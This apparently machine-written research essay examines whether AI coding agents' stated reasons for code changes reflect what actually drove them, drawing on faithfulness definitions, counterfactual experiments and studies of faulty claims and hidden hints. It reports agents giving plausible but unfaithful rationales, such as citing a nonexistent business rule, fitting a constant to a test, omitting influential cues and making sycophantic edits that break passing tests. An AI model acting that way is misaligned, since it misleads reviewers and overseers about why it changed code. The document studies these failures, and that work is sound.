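# Do the reasons an AI coding agent gives for its changes reflect what drove them?

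## What a coding agent displays, and what it would mean for a reason to be the real one

An AI coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read files, edit code and run commands. An operator, the person who sets the task, describes a bug or a missing feature in ordinary language and gets back changed code. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot agents all work this way. The agent also writes text about the code, and much of that text gives reasons for the changes. For example, the agent may say that it changed a line because a value could be empty, or that it removed a function because nothing called it.

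A rationale is any text in which the agent gives a reason for a change, whenever the model writes it. Reviewers read rationales when they decide whether to accept a change, and auditors read them later to work out how a fault got into a program. Both tend to assume that the stated reason is why the code looks as it does. They may be right, but the model generates the reason as text, just as it generates the code, and it can produce a fitting reason for a change that came about in some other way. Whether stated reasons match real ones is the question of faithfulness, which researchers were already debating for simpler language systems in 2020.

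### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex. The harness, a layer of ordinary software around the model, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working directory and the operator's request. The model then generates text that is either a message to the operator or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as list the files in a folder. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls. The turn ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, and control returns to the operator.

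Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates the cycle with a session where the operator asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." Each change to the code is an edit, and the edits that the agent submits together are the patch.

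In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) represent such a run as a trajectory, a sequence of triples T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)], where t is a thought in natural language, a is an action such as an edit or a test run, and r is the result. The model writes the thoughts and requests the actions, while the compiler or the test runner produces the results. The harness also keeps a tool-call log, a record of the actions it has executed. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness saves every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the operator's machine. An operator can therefore check a claim about actions, such as "I ran the tests", against a record the model did not write, although that record does not show what caused the actions.

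The prompt also contains text that the operator didn't type. Anthropic's guide lists what Claude Code adds: the project's instruction files, the instructions for the current output style, notes that a file has changed on disk, and the attribution lines for commits. Anthropic says that if the agent follows a rule the operator never wrote, the rule may have come from this added context. So some of what shapes an edit is in text that the operator never saw. When a session grows long, the harness also replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may leave out detailed instructions from the beginning. The model may then generate an edit without some of what the operator wrote.

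### The texts, in the order the model writes them

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the raw text a reasoning model generates before it acts. Providers often show operators of commercial agents a shortened version, called a reasoning summary, instead. The Codex session that Bolin prints has a reasoning entry with a few readable lines of summary next to an encrypted block. Anthropic's development kit has a display setting that controls whether a developer receives the text of the model's thinking. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models write on three channels: "analysis" for the chain of thought, "commentary" for tool calls and progress notes, and "final" for the answer. In its guide to that format, OpenAI tells developers not to show the analysis channel to end users, because it did not train the models to meet the same safety standards there as in the final answer.

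While it works, the agent may also post running commentary in short messages that announce a plan or the next few steps. These messages are written for the operator, but they do not always stay in view. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends a prompt that reminds the model that the interface collapses the commentary once the final answer appears.

The completion report comes at the end of the loop and is the only text many operators read. The prompt just mentioned tells the model to write this report anew for its reader, without copying or closely paraphrasing its reasoning, because during long tasks the model can carry private shorthand from its reasoning into the answer and make it hard to read. If a developer uses this prompt, any reason in the report is one the model has reworded for its reader after making the edits.

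If the work goes into a shared code base, the agent also writes for colleagues. A commit is a saved unit of change with a message attached, and a pull request is a proposal to merge commits into the common code, with a description for reviewers. Both remain available after the session ends. Since March 2026, commit messages from Copilot's agent have included a permanent link to the session logs, which GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) presents as a way to "understand why Copilot made a change". GitHub's documentation page *Managing agent sessions* describes the logs as showing Copilot's "internal reasoning", and an earlier announcement, *Manage Copilot coding agent tasks in Visual Studio Code* (2025), invited users to see there "the rationale behind Copilot's commits". The logs do contain what the model wrote and did, but GitHub also assumes that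 the written part contains the cause of the edits, which is a separate question.

The last kind of display is an answer to a question someone asks afterwards. GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026) describes a feature that lets the chat assistant pull in the logs of a finished session, so the user can ask "what changed, what was validated, and why". The assistant then answers from a record of an earlier run. A new Claude Code session starts without that record unless the operator resumes the old session, though notes the agent saved to its memory files may survive.

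The order matters because only text written before an edit can influence it. A reasoning trace or commentary might do so, but a completion report cannot have influenced the patch it describes. It can influence the next one, because the harness includes earlier messages in the prompt for each new turn. If an agent gives a mistaken reason in its report on Monday's change and the operator continues the same conversation on Tuesday, the model's prompt will contain the mistake.

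### An invented example: the discount cap

The following made-up case is simple enough that each possible cause of the agent's change can be stated in one sentence. A shop's software computes an order total as price × (1 − discount). A user files an issue, a short written complaint in the project's tracker, saying that large discounts give wrong totals but not what the right totals would be. The repository, the folder that holds the project's code and its history, contains one relevant test, which the agent can read. The test checks that the total is 50 when the price is 100 and the discount is 0.7. The existing code returns 30, so the test fails.

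The agent adds a line that caps discounts at 0.5. The total becomes 100 × (1 − 0.5) = 50, and the test passes. The agent writes in its completion report that "the business rule caps discounts at 50%". No such rule appears in the repository's code, comments or documentation.

The cap could have come from the issue text, the test or a convention learned in training. The issue text drew attention to large discounts, and a cap is an obvious way to deal with them, but the text gave no number. The agent could have worked out 0.5 from the test, which expects 50 from a price of 100. Or, if the model saw a lot of shop software in training that limits discounts to half the price, it may simply tend to write half in code like this. More than one of these explanations may be right. The issue may explain why the agent changed the discount code at all, and the test or the convention may explain the figure.

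### One sentence, three questions

Suppose a coding agent writes, "I capped discounts at 0.5 because the business rule caps discounts at 50%." A reader can use this sentence to answer three questions: what the agent changed, why the change is right, and what caused the agent to make it. The word "because" can introduce either a justification or a cause, and the "why" in a product announcement has the same ambiguity.

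The code alone shows what changed, and the sentence describes that correctly. Whether the change is right depends on the shop, and nothing in the repository supports the justification in the sentence. But suppose the company does have a pricing policy with a 50% limit, in a document that the agent could not open. The sentence would then be true about both what changed and why the change is correct, and a reviewer who looked up the policy would confirm it. It could still be wrong about what caused the change. If the model arrived at 0.5 by working backwards from the test, the policy played no part. With a different total in the test, the agent would have written a different cap and might well have cited a different rule.

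*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, who calls an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. She distinguishes this from a correct argument for the solution. A faithful explanation can also be mistaken. For example, an agent might find a comment about a "50% off week", misread it as a permanent limit and cap discounts for that reason. If its rationale cited the comment, it would accurately describe why the agent made the change, even though it would be wrong about the shop's discount policy.

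A reviewer who only wants to know whether to merge the patch mainly needs an answer to the second question. The third matters when the operator wants to predict what the agent will do next time. An agent that found a policy and applied it will probably look for policies again, while one that fitted a constant to a test will probably do the same with other tests, including tests with errors in them.

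### Faithful, plausible, accurate, complete

The standard terms, plausible and faithful, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. A coding agent's rationale is faithful if it names the factors that drove the edit, but it can convince a reader without doing so. As an example of how explanations can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an extra component that writes explanations and is trained on ones written by people. That component learns what explanations sound like, but there is no guarantee that it learns anything about the decision.

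They add that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, the most natural way to check, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Reviewers who rate rationales as good or bad are measuring plausibility. Comparing rationales with a correct answer does not help either. A wrong edit has causes just as a right one does, and a faithful account of them will score badly against the correct answer.

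Accuracy and completeness are separate from these properties. A rationale is accurate if what it says about the code, the repository and the agent's actions is true. It is complete if it includes every factor that drove the edit. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) report in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* that Barez and colleagues include completeness in their definition of faithfulness, along with procedural soundness and causal relevance. A separate term is more useful for coding agents because a rationale often names one real cause and omits another.

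Suppose the issue in the discount example led the agent to the discount code, and the test supplied the figure. We would then judge four reports on the same patch as follows.

| What the agent writes | Accurate | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The business rule caps discounts at 50%, so I capped them." | No | No | No |
| The same sentence, where the company has such a policy but the agent never saw it | Yes | No | No |
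| "I chose 0.5 because it gives the 50 in the test." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The issue pointed to large discounts. I chose 0.5 because it gives the 50 in the test. I found no rule that sets a cap." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table has no column for plausibility because plausibility depends on the reader. A hurried reviewer may well find the first sentence the most convincing of the four, since it appeals to a rule and raises no doubts, whereas the reviewer could object to the third that fitting a number to a test is not a fix. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is better understood as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation, and lists justification and persuasion among the purposes of explaining. A pull-request description openly serves both purposes, because it is meant to get a change accepted. That is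 a legitimate aim, but it differs from reporting what caused the change.

### What counts as a driver

"Drove the edit" needs a testable definition, and the usual one is counterfactual. A factor drove an edit if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would have changed the edit. In the example, the test's expected value drove the edit if the agent would have written a cap of 0.6 had the test checked for 40 instead of 50.

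*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) puts the same idea into symbols for question answering. A model receives a prompt X and gives a decision Y. The experimenter then inserts one phrase, Δ, into the prompt, and the model gives a new decision Y′ and an explanation Z′. If Y′ differs from Y, the phrase had influence, and a faithful explanation has to mention it. In the paper's example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to help. If adding "secretly" before "stayed" changes the answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit, the explanation has to mention "secretly" to be faithful.

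Each trial falls into one of four categories: influence with mention, influence without mention, mention without influence, and neither. The disclosure rate is the share of trials with influence that also have a mention. On its own, this rate can be misleadingly high, since a model that lists every phrase in the prompt as a reason would score 100%. Cheah and colleagues therefore prefer the correlation between influence and mention over a whole set of trials, which uses all four categories and is zero for a model that always or never mentions the phrase.

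For an agent, "would have changed" has to be a matter of probability, because models sample their output and the same prompt may produce different edits on different runs. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) writes each reasoning step as a function of the query, the earlier steps and the model's weights, plus a noise term for the sampling: sᵢ = fᵢ(q, s₍<ᵢ₎; θ) + εᵢ. A driver is then a factor that changes how often an edit occurs. If the agent wrote the 0.5 cap in nine runs out of ten with the test present and in two out of ten without it, the test would be a strong driver, though not an all-or-nothing one. A driver also has to be defined relative to a particular aspect of the edit. If rewording the issue changed a variable name but not the cap, the wording would not count as a driver of the cap.

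Khanzadeh's equation also includes reasoning steps among the things an experimenter can change, so one can ask whether the edit would have been different had the model written something else beforehand. Cheah and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, the property defined above, from causal faithfulness. An explanation has the first if it reflects the decision process and the second if the decision depends on it. *RFEval* (2026) bases its definition on dependence and also requires the model's stance to stay consistent from the reasoning through to the answer. A coding agent's reasoning can be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. For example, a model might write "the business rule caps discounts at 50%" in its trace before the edit, and the cap in the code might depend on that sentence, even though the model took the 50% from the test and didn't mention the test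 there.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation without reference to causes, as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is close to what an operator wants, and it often leads to the same judgment as the causal definition. A reader who believes the business-rule explanation will expect the cap to stay at 0.5 whatever total the test contains, and will be wrong if the test drove the edit. But an explanation can also improve predictions when it is only correlated with the cause. A remark that the agent "prefers round numbers" might do this without naming anything that produced the edit. The causal definition is therefore the safer guide for deciding what to change in a repository or a prompt.

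On either definition, faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation is an approximation and so loses information, which means a determined critic can always find some input where the explanation and the model disagree. They ask for standards for calling a method faithful enough for a given use. A two-sentence report on a 400-line patch will omit nearly everything that shaped the patch, so an omission should count against the report only if the operator needed the missing information.

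### Two sufficient causes

The counterfactual definition has a problem when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the test would have led the agent to the 0.5 cap without any learned convention, and the convention would have led it there without the test. Removing just one of them leaves the cap in place, so by the definition neither is a driver, although the cap plainly had a cause. An experiment that varies one factor at a time would show no influence from the test's expected value, and would penalize the agent for mentioning it.

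One solution is to vary the factors in combination and count each as a driver if it makes a difference when the other is removed. The test file is easy to edit, but a convention learned in training is not in the repository, so an operator can change its influence only indirectly, for instance by instructing the agent to use another limit or by running a different model on the same task. This method can also count a factor that played no part in the run. The model may have taken the number from the test, and would have used the convention only if the test had been missing. Distinguishing a factor that had an effect from one that was only a fallback requires evidence about the run itself, from the reasoning trace or from measurements inside the model.

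When either of two causes would have been enough to produce a change, a rationale that names only one of them is true but incomplete. This usually matters little to the operator, but the omission is serious if the missing cause is the one that would produce a bad edit elsewhere.

### One cause at several levels

The same cause can also have several true descriptions. One could say that the agent wrote 0.5 because of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a prompt into text. One could also say that it did so because a certain feature was active, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers have matched to a concept such as "the value this test expects". Or one could say that the agent took the test to be the specification. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code uses this last kind of description throughout, and explains that by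 "Claude decides" it means the model doing the reasoning.

These causes are compatible, so the fact that matrix multiplication produced an edit is no reason to reject a rationale for it. The weights are involved in every edit the model makes, so citing them does not distinguish one edit from another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, and cites the philosopher James Woodward's view that a causal explanation consists of claims about what would happen if someone altered the state in question. That requirement applies at every level. "It took the test to be the specification" implies that changing the test will change the cap to match. "The feature for the expected value was active" implies that suppressing the feature will change the cap. Someone can test either prediction and find it false.

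A rationale in plain English nearly always describes the agent's beliefs, and judging it at that level rather than at the level of inputs can change whether it counts as accurate. In the discount example, suppose the learned convention produced the cap, which the agent attributed to a business rule. At the level of inputs, this explanation is wrong, because nothing the agent read contained such a rule. At the level of beliefs, it may be a fair description of a model that treats a 50% limit as something shops have. The explanation would then be roughly faithful to the agent though inaccurate about the repository, and the operator would be mistaken to search for the rule there.

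## Whether edits depend on the reasoning written before them

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. When a coding agent writes a reasoning trace and then an edit, the model computes the edit from the trace as well as the issue, the files and the test results. The trace can therefore cause the edit. If the model in the discount example writes "the test expects 50, so the cap must be 0.5", it can then copy 0.5 from the trace into the code.

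The edit may not depend on that sentence, because the test file is also in the prompt and the model may work out 0.5 directly from the test. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) distinguishes three roles for a trace: it may carry out computation that the next action needs, leave notes for later decisions, or describe a decision without causing it. An operator can't tell which role a trace played by reading it, because the words could be the same in each case.

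How much a model needs its chain of thought depends partly on the task. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) contains a theorem about replacing a chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content. The theorem shows that when a task is one long series of dependent steps, accuracy depends entirely on that content. Few edits are likely to be that demanding. A model can cap a discount without written steps, because it takes one division, but may well need them to follow a value through eight function calls.

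### Changing the text to see whether the output changes

Experimenters test whether a model used its written reasoning by altering that reasoning, letting the model continue and comparing the results. Mouseli and Moayedi credit Lanham and colleagues (2023) with tests that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or replace it with filler. Later researchers have also deleted single steps and swapped in reasoning from other cases. The possible results of such tests on a coding agent would mean the following.

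| Change to the trace | If the edit changes | If the edit stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and force an edit | The missing part still mattered | The model had already settled on the edit, or never needed the trace |
| Insert an error | The model built on the error | The model ignored the error, or noticed and corrected it |
| Delete one step | The edit needed that step | The step did nothing, or the same information was available elsewhere |
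| Replace it with filler, such as a row of dots | The content mattered | Extra computation was enough, or the model didn't need the trace |
| Transplant reasoning from another case | The model followed the text over the facts in front of it | The model relied on the rest of the prompt |

An unchanged edit is harder to interpret than a changed one. Khanzadeh inverted the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o agent and let it write the remaining steps again. The answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of science cases but only 20% of mathematical ones, and he concludes that much of the reasoning is theatre. But he also reports that, in a later step, the agent often identified the contradiction and returned to its usual answer. If the agent wrote that correction down, its reasoning still matches the answer. *RFEval* counts stated corrections as faithful and silent ones as unfaithful. Khanzadeh's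 figures are weak evidence in any case, since he describes a set of 500 queries but audits 30 traces, none of them about code.

A model may also be right to disregard a rationale. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The experimenters injected a plausible but wrong rationale for one action in each pair. The original model took the action the rationale supported in 81.75% of pairs. After training to judge which of two actions is better, it did so in 28.25%.

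### How many steps the answer needs

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and measured how often the answer changed, a rate they call step necessity. Step necessity ranged from 0% for Qwen3.5-122B when judging whether a film review was positive to 92.5% for DeepSeek-R1-70B on school mathematics. Writing out its steps raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy in mathematics from 2% to 96%, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

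They describe reasoning as decorative when it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that matter individually. But the trace may contain several routes to the answer, so that losing a step from one does no harm. They reply that with k sufficient routes, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on film reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. In fact, the bound implies at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to make every single deletion harmless. This is the problem of two sufficient causes again, and deleting one sentence at a time cannot solve it.

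The rate also depends heavily on the procedure. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), one can delete more than 90% of individual steps on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, without changing the answer that a judge produces. This held for all four models at every level of difficulty. Both studies tested models from DeepSeek's R1 family on mathematics, yet the first found over 90% of steps necessary and the second found over 90% dispensable. They used different problems and different ways of obtaining an answer from the shortened text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) supports the second result, reporting that in the vast majority of cases no intervention on a single step had a meaningful effect. Neither Basu and Chakraborty's six tasks nor MATH-500 involves code repositories, so there is little basis for applying either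 figure to a coding agent.

Experiments that cut the reasoning trace short give more consistent results. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) measured the probability of each possible answer after every reasoning step. Models typically moved from passing guesses to a stable answer well before the end, often in one step, and later steps did not change that answer's probability. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) studied an agent that moves through a small maze drawn in text, forcing it to choose a direction at many points in its reasoning. The agent's preference changed six times on average before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through the trace. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also find the sentence where the agent committed to a choice in words. The preference had settled before that sentence in 99.87%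 of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens.

If coding agents behave the same way, an agent may write "so I'll cap discounts at 0.5" hundreds of tokens after the outcome was settled. Reasons that first appear after that point did not settle the outcome, although they may correctly report what did. The earlier text does seem to affect the outcome. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted the opening of the reasoning from another decision and then forced the model to act, its action tended to follow the transplanted text.

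### An agent with the wrong reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment is closer to coding, since their agent issues commands in a small file system. It has to archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. A background job sometimes flips the lock on a file. The agent sees which file changed but not whether it is now locked, so it has to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, 1.4% to 2.3% did. In a separate test on saved histories, a row of dots as long as the model's own reasoning gave no such benefit.

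Most of the benefit came from reasoning written immediately before the action. Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt helped little across eight turns, but more across sixteen. Earlier reasoning could also cause errors if it was out of date. In some cases, a file became locked after the agent had noted that it was unlocked, and the agent could not reason again before acting. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 such cases when its earlier reasoning was in the prompt, and in 10 when it was not.

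The researchers then swapped the reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file with its original reasoning, but did so in 43 of 114 pairs with reasoning written for the unlocked version. With the same reasoning, changing the history affected the move in at most two pairs. This is strong evidence that the reasoning can cause an action, even against the facts in the prompt. However, the evidence comes from two small models by one developer, and the second, Qwen3.5-9B, hardly responded to the swap when the lock had changed since the start.

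In another test, which bears more directly on stated reasons, the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock and left the rest of the trace alone. The move changed in just one pair. They infer that the action follows the trace's conclusions and plan. On this evidence, if someone changed "the business rule caps discounts at 50%" to "there is no business rule" in the discount example but left "so I'll write a cap of 0.5" in place, the agent would probably still write the cap. The reason may still have mattered earlier, by leading the model to write the plan. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the reason and let the model write the rest of the trace again.

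### Faulty claims in 400 coding runs

The most detailed evidence on real coding tasks comes from *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), a study of 400 trajectories. The researchers tested an older and a newer reasoning model from each of two families, DeepSeek (V3.2 and V4.1-Flash) and Qwen (3.6-27B and 3.8-27B). They ran each model in the same simple harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software issues with tests that decide whether a patch succeeds. They chose open-weight models because commercial providers typically hide the raw reasoning.

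Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, extracted every checkable claim about the task from the reasoning at each step, such as what a function returns or what the issue requires. It had to support each claim with a verbatim quotation, and it did not see the correct patch or the test results. This produced 76,537 claims, or 191 per trajectory, from passages that make up 18.5% of the reasoning. The rest is about planning edits, navigating the repository and tracking progress. Two of the researchers checked 2,149 of the claims and accepted 93.3%.

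An agent running on the same model then judged each claim against the original repository and the documentation of the libraries it uses. It could run code but saw neither the coding agent's patch nor the rest of the trajectory. It refuted 11.2% of the claims. The researchers examined 896 of these refutations and confirmed 86.3% of them, so they estimate that 9.6% of all the claims were faulty. They treat this as a lower bound because they did not look for errors the judging agent had missed. Claims about what the task required were faulty 5.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for claims about existing code and 14.7% for claims that a particular fix would work.

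Most of these mistakes did no visible damage. Of the 212 successful trajectories, 96.7% contained at least one faulty claim, and the two trajectories with the most faulty claims, 128 each, both succeeded. Sometimes the agent found its mistake, or the patch did not rely on the claim. In one run, the agent claimed that every entry in a list used an automatically generated name. One existing entry didn't, but the entry the agent added did, so the patch handled the new entry correctly.

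For each of the 188 failing patches, one of two researchers wrote a correction that made it pass, then read the whole trace for faulty claims related to the defects. A claim qualified if correcting it would have given the agent a chance of avoiding the defect. They found 182 such claims, linked to 127 of the 188 patches. These made up about one in 26 of the faulty claims in those trajectories. For each claim, they replayed the run to just before submission, sent a user message correcting the claim, and asked the agent to revise and resubmit the patch. In 162 of the 182 replays (89.0%), the new patch fixed the linked defect. The median revision was 13 lines, compared with 101 for the original patches. Only 21 replays resolved the whole task, because other defects remained or, in some cases, the tests didn't cover the repaired behaviour.

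### A firewall rule

In one case, the agent, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, worked on the iptables support in Ansible, a tool for configuring computers automatically. Iptables is a Linux firewall program that groups its rules into chains. Some chains, including INPUT, FORWARD and OUTPUT, are built in, and users can define others. The agent claimed in its reasoning that whenever a check for a rule fails, the code must then check that the chain exists. The second check is necessary only for user-defined chains. The agent's patch also ran it for built-in chains, and the patch failed.

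The checking agent refuted the claim by citing the iptables manual, which lists the built-in chains, and by running the program in an isolated environment, where the rule check alone was enough for a rule in OUTPUT. The researchers sent the coding agent a message explaining how the two kinds of chain differ. The coding agent changed its patch to skip the extra check for built-in chains, and the patch then passed.

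The claim matches the defect, but there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have written the claim and then followed it when writing the code. A wrong assumption about iptables may have produced both the claim and the code, in which case deleting the claim would not have changed the code. Or the model may have been going to add the second check anyway, because it tends to check that things exist, and written the claim as a justification. The correction would remove the extra check in all three cases.

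In the second history, the claim would still be faithful in the explanatory sense, because the misconception it states led to the edit. An operator who corrected that misconception would be addressing the cause of the edit. In the third, the claim would be a rationalization, and an operator who relied on it would misunderstand why the agent adds such checks.

### Does the replay show that the claims caused the defects?

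Wang and colleagues conclude that the claims cause the defects rather than merely occurring alongside them, because the agents change the code where and how the correction indicates. The replay does not establish this, because the correction arrives after the agent has written the patch and adds a fact the agent did not have or had not used. Similarly, a programmer who fixes a bug after a reviewer's comment has not shown what led to the bug. The replay does show that an agent can connect a corrected claim to the right lines and repair them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 made the linked repair in every replay and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 77.0%, but this difference could reflect how well each model follows a correction rather than how much its original patch depended on the claim.

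The methods section describes no control message. A simple one would ask the agent to check its patch again and resubmit, without saying what was wrong. Another would correct a faulty claim unrelated to any defect. These controls matter because coding agents often change code merely because someone suggests there is a problem. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) found that agents unnecessarily edited already-fixed code in 35% to 65% of cases when given an out-of-date bug report. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, describes an agent whose code passed all 153 tests. After a complaint that identified no failing case, the agent rewrote the code and broke three of them.

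Still, a general readiness to edit is unlikely to explain most of the 89%. The repairs were small and in the right place, and an agent would not learn from a vague complaint that OUTPUT needs no second check. The count may also include some errors, because the researcher who identified a claim also judged whether the new patch had fixed its defect. Even perfect controls and independent judges would not remove the main weakness, which is that the message contains the information needed for the repair.

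A better experiment would intervene earlier and send no message. In the Ansible case, the experimenter would copy the run after the agent has written the claim but before it has written the code. The experimenter would leave some copies unchanged, delete the claim from others, and delete an unrelated sentence of similar length from the rest. After running 20 continuations of each kind, the experimenter would count the patches with the redundant check. If the check appeared in 18 of the unchanged copies and 5 of those with the claim deleted, the claim had a large effect. If the counts were similar, the new traces might show that the model had written the claim again, which would suggest a persistent misconception. Deleting the claim is a better test than correcting it, because a deletion gives the agent no new facts. In the reverse experiment, the experimenter would insert the false claim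 into a run that had gone well and see whether the defect appeared.

Wang and colleagues replayed from so late a point because going back further may produce a patch too different from the original to compare line by line. Instead of comparing lines, an experimenter could write a test for each defect and measure how often the defect occurs. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) already uses the method of copying a run at a chosen turn, to assign credit to individual decisions when training coding agents. In one example, an agent correctly edits a component at turn 12 of 16, while the copy tries a broader rewrite at that turn and breaks a test that had previously passed. The experiment on claims would have to change the reasoning rather than sample a different edit, and it would need many continuations because one alternative run could differ by chance.

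### Defects with no reason behind them

For the other 61 failing patches, Wang and colleagues found no faulty claim directly linked to a defect. Some defects arose only when the agent made the edit. In one run, Qwen3.6 wrote part of its patch by hand in diff format, which includes a count of the lines that follow. It declared 77 lines but wrote 81, so the submitted file was cut short and the program would not build. The trace contained no mistaken belief, so even an honest account of the agent's reasons would not have revealed the fault.

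In other cases the reasoning was correct, but the edit did not follow it. DeepSeek-V3.2 planned to move a group of functions, including `solr_update`, to a new file. It deleted `solr_update` from the old file and imported it from the new one, but never added it to the new file. An operator who read only the reasoning would believe the function had been moved.

Even where the researchers found a linked claim, it usually accounted for only part of the failure. On average, the repairs tied to such claims made up 40.1% of the lines needed to correct those patches. Wang and colleagues recommend tracing each changed passage back to the reasoning that motivates it, to find edits the agent never discussed, and tracing each conclusion forward to the patch, to find any that the agent left out or contradicted. The agent's reasoning may still omit a cue that influenced the edit, so a rationale that passes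 both checks may be incomplete.

In 2025, Bouzenia and Pradel took 120 trajectories from three agents and labelled whether each action fitted the thought just before it. Mismatches were rare, at 1.4% for RepairAgent, 3.2% for OpenHands and 3.7% for AutoCodeRover. They were more common in failing runs than in successful ones, at 3.5% against 1.0% for OpenHands and 4.8% against 0% for AutoCodeRover. A mismatch could also prolong a run. In one case, RepairAgent found a plausible fix and set out to refine it but submitted an empty fix, and the run continued from iteration 6 to iteration 38.

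These rates come from old systems. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, and the AutoCodeRover trajectories are from its first version. Bouzenia and Pradel expected newer reasoning models to do better because of their built-in self-criticism. *MindForge* (2026) still reports an example of the problem. An agent correctly identified why its program's help text differed from the reference version and described the edit that would fix it, but then displayed the help text again instead of making the edit.

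A low mismatch rate is also limited evidence that the agent's stated reasons are the real ones. The labels record only whether an action fits the preceding thought, and an agent can correctly state what it will do but give the wrong reason, as it does in the business-rule sentence of the discount example.

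## Influences that the written reasoning leaves out

A coding agent can follow its written reasoning closely and still omit something that shaped the edit. In the discount example, the agent cites a business rule in its trace but not the test that supplied the figure. Cutting or altering the trace would not reveal the test's influence. To detect such an omission, an experimenter has to know about the influence in advance, which is easiest if the experimenter planted it.

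### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes it, they added misleading features to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by letting the labels of the correct answers follow a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, and their written reasoning did not mention it. Young's own experiment follows the same plan in four steps:

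1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a hint, and record its answer and its reasoning trace.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random as the target, add a hint that points to it, and ask again.
3. Count the hint as an influence only if the model switches from another option to the target.
4. In those cases alone, check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is the disclosure rate:

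disclosure rate = (trials in which the hint changed the answer and the trace mentions it) ÷ (trials in which the hint changed the answer)

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 trials with a hint. The model switches to the target in 300 of them, and the hint appears in the trace in 90 of those. The disclosure rate is 90 ÷ 300, or 30%. The other 700 trials are left out of the calculation because the hint changed nothing in them, so leaving it out of the trace omits no cause. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 9%, which depends as much on how often hints change the model's answer as on how often the model discloses them.

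Step 3 only approximates the counterfactual definition of a driver. Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, and a model may change its answer just because the prompt is slightly different. If these accidental switches spread evenly over the other three options, a third of them would land on the target and count as influence. The model has no influence to disclose in those cases, so they lower the measured rate. Asking each question several times without the hint would show how common accidental switches are.

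### Rates for different models and cues

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. According to Young, they found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions.

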